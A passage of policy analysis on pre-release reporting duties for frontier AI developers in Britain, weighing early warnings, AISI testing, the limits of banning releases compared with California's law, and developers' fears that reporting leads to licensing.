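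Officials would still have four days to warn water companies, ask AISI to test the model and press the developer to wait. A company might also behave better if it expected someone to read its reports. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to improve their performance when they expected an audit, though a company under pressure to release a model may respond differently.

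The value of a power to stop a release also depends on where the developer is based. The Tony Blair Institute doubted that Britain could block a release worldwide without other countries' help. If Britain banned only domestic sales, criminals abroad could still use the model against British targets, while British security teams could not use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. An early warning may therefore be more useful to Britain than a ban. Several of the leading developers are based in California, where an order could prevent a release anywhere, so the lack of a power to stop releases is a stronger objection to California's law than to a British one.

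Some companies may oppose reporting because they expect it to lead to licensing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* gives them some reason to expect this, because it describes regulation that starts with simple notices and ends with risk assessments that could prevent a training run. Parliament could reassure them by passing an Act that gave ministers no power to require approval. Officials who received an alarming report would then have to rely on warnings and persuasion until Parliament passed another law.
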